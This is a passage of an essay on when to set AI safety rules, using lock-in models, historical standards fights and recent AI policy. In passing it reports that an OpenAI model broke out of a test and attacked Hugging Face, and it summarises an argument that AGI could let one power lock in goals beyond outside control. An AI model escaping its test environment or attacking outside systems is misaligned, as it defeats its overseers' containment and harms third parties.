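With a = 3 and b = 1, the density is 3x², so the chance that A ends up with more than half is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5 per cent.

Now suppose that 30 adoptions have split evenly before two governments in a row choose A. The urn then holds 18 A balls and 16 B balls. The chance of a lasting majority for A is about 64 per cent, the same as the chance of getting at most 17 heads in 33 tosses of a fair coin. Starting from that even split, A would need about seven adoptions in a row to gain as much as it did from two at the start.

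After the two early adoptions, however, A is still unlikely to take almost the whole market. Its expected final share is 75 per cent, and its chance of ending above 90 per cent is 27 per cent.

The model doesn't account for whether A is any good, and it never removes a ball, although legislatures can repeal laws. It also gives every adopter equal weight, but a single federal law could override all the state laws or make their rules national. The Trump administration has sought to override them since December 2025. The adopters are also less independent than they look. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the European code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped to write both the code and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The number of governments that chose published frameworks is therefore weak evidence that frameworks work.

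### How one standard can take the whole market

The economist Brian Arthur described a more extreme outcome in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two kinds of customer arrive in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, but each technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

For example, suppose customers choose between technologies A and B. They value their natural favourite 2 points more than the other, and each earlier adoption adds half a point to a technology's value. Once A is five adoptions ahead, its advantage from popularity is 2.5 points, so even people who naturally prefer B choose A from then on, and A's share approaches 100 per cent. One technology always gains such a lead eventually, after 25 adoptions on average with these numbers, and it may be the one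 that would have served people worse.

Unlike in the urn, an early lead here helps no more than a later lead of the same size. With these numbers, a lead of two gives A a 70 per cent chance of winning, whether it comes at the start or after 30 evenly split adoptions. The reason to act early is that one side may already have won by the 30th adoption.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that this kind of harmful lock-in happens often. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they examined its most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, which many people believed had beaten a faster layout designed by August Dvorak. They found that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor and that Dvorak had probably been involved in the best-known trial of it. A 1956 study for the General Services Administration had found that retraining typists on it was not worthwhile. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*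 (1995) they added that a bad choice is a market failure only if people could have avoided it with what they knew at the time. If a better standard is worth more than the cost of switching, its owner can make money by helping people switch.

This objection is weaker for laws than for keyboards, because nobody owns a better safety rule or can profit by paying governments to adopt it. But a legislature can move every company to a new rule on the same day, so companies don't have to wait for each other to switch, as users of IPv4 internet addresses did. Whether a poor safety law lasts therefore probably depends less on coordination than on who gains from keeping it, such as auditors with contracts or companies just below the threshold where the law applies.

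### The case for setting norms early

Governments are sometimes open to ambitious ideas only briefly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several describe the years from 1944 to 1951, when leading politicians and scientists seriously considered giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for such a body, partly because the plan seemed designed to preserve the American lead.

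In 2023, OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models, and world leaders met to discuss AI safety. By 2025, the US government was more worried about overregulation. The US never adopted licensing, but published safety frameworks survived because the leading companies were already writing them. This supports setting norms early, although it also suggests that the norms that last are the ones companies find easy to accept.

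There may also be too little time to start safety work later. Hatz reports an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that Soviet spies obtained secrets even from the atomic bomb project. Ord concludes that the first company to build very powerful AI should expect rivals close behind, which will leave it little time to begin work on safety.

Companies also learn by trying to follow a norm. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to build the better filters it introduced in May 2025 to block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. A norm that isn't yet practical for companies to follow may still be useful later. Under its new policy, Anthropic will consider stronger safeguards if it has a clear lead over its competitors, and it could start with an agreed list of safeguards if one existed.

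Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any mental work a person can. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a set of goals almost perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or longer.

Human institutions drift from their founders' aims because people die, successors disagree and old instructions don't fit new situations. An AI system need not die, and its operators could store many exact copies, compare them to correct errors, and consult a copy of the original whenever a rule's meaning was in doubt. If an institution that relied on such a system also had more economic and military power than anyone else, no outsider could overthrow it.

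Finnveden and his co-authors claim that this is technically feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that developers can make an AI system pursue the intended goals, and that one power, or several acting together, can dominate the rest. If they are right, the rules in force when such systems arrive could matter far more than any internet protocol. That is a reason to settle early who may control these systems, but also to be cautious, since a mistaken rule could last as long as a good one.

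### The case for waiting

The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, criticised the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for claiming that regulators had missed a chance to secure the internet in the 1970s. In 1975 there were no smartphones, hardly any personal computers and no public internet. The group argued that regulators would have guessed wrong about most later problems, and that telephone companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue. It thinks useful foresight extends three or four years at most. It prefers to regulate particular uses of AI, such as flight control, and to correct problems as they appear.

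The group is right about 1975. Its other historical example, the failure of the official OSI network standards, is weaker because public money also funded the rival that won. The group's limit of three or four years would still allow laws like SB 53, which cover models companies are building now. Its claim that advanced models had not transformed hacking was soon outdated. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help.

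Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that early licensing rules would leave the full power of AI with a few companies. Everyone else would get a restricted service, and anyone who wanted to compete would need permission from a board that the established companies might come to influence. He warned that by the time people saw the damage, those companies could be too powerful for governments to reverse it.

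OpenAI's call for licensing in 2023 gives this worry some support. The worry applies much less to publishing frameworks, and SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. Howard also argued that developing a model can't do harm, because a model is only a mathematical function until someone uses it. But developers use their models while testing them, and the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test.

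The lack of good evidence is a harder problem, and it clearly illustrates the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic expected its thresholds to show everyone when a model had become dangerous. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also unclear. By the time such trials finish, developers have released more powerful models. A law written in 2023 with fixed test scores would probably have relied on the wrong measures. Williams and Freund likewise warn the industry against settling on one approach too soon.

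The slow arrival of evidence is a better reason to oppose fixed technical limits than to oppose disclosure requirements, because regulators need companies' results to learn which limits make sense. Regulators also have little reason to expect that waiting a year or two will settle the matter, since the models keep changing before the trials can finish.

### Whether past leads can predict AI's window

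If earlier technologies had similar rule leads, their average might show how long people have to shape AI before binding rules arrive. The main estimates are 0 years for cryptography, about 5 each for packet networks and personal computers, and about 21 for open-source software, an average of just under 8.

One way to test this average is to predict each technology's lead from the average of the other three. The prediction for open-source software is 3.3 years, which is almost 18 years too short. The prediction for cryptography is 10.3 years, but it had no lead because a rule already applied. The predictions for packet networks and personal computers are each 3.7 years too long. The average error is almost nine years, which is longer than the average lead itself.

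The whole range, from 0 to 21 years, doesn't help much in predicting AI's lead. Even if AI and the four earlier technologies were random draws from the same population, AI's lead would fall within the range of the other four only 60 per cent of the time. The four are not a random sample, and AI differs from them in cost and in who controls it. The rule lead for AI was about five years counting from 2012, or four months counting from ChatGPT's release. The average of the earlier leads would not have predicted either figure.

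Hatz's review suggests that researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology mostly do so to describe strategic problems, to learn which policies might fail, and to show that governments have considered bold proposals before. These more modest uses of history don't require the two technologies to develop at the same speed.

AI safety norms can still change after the first binding rule. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records four further revisions between April and July 2026, so company policies are still easy to change. State laws are harder to change, but their first scheduled review is due within weeks. A federal law that overrode state laws would probably be the hardest to change, and Congress has not yet passed one.
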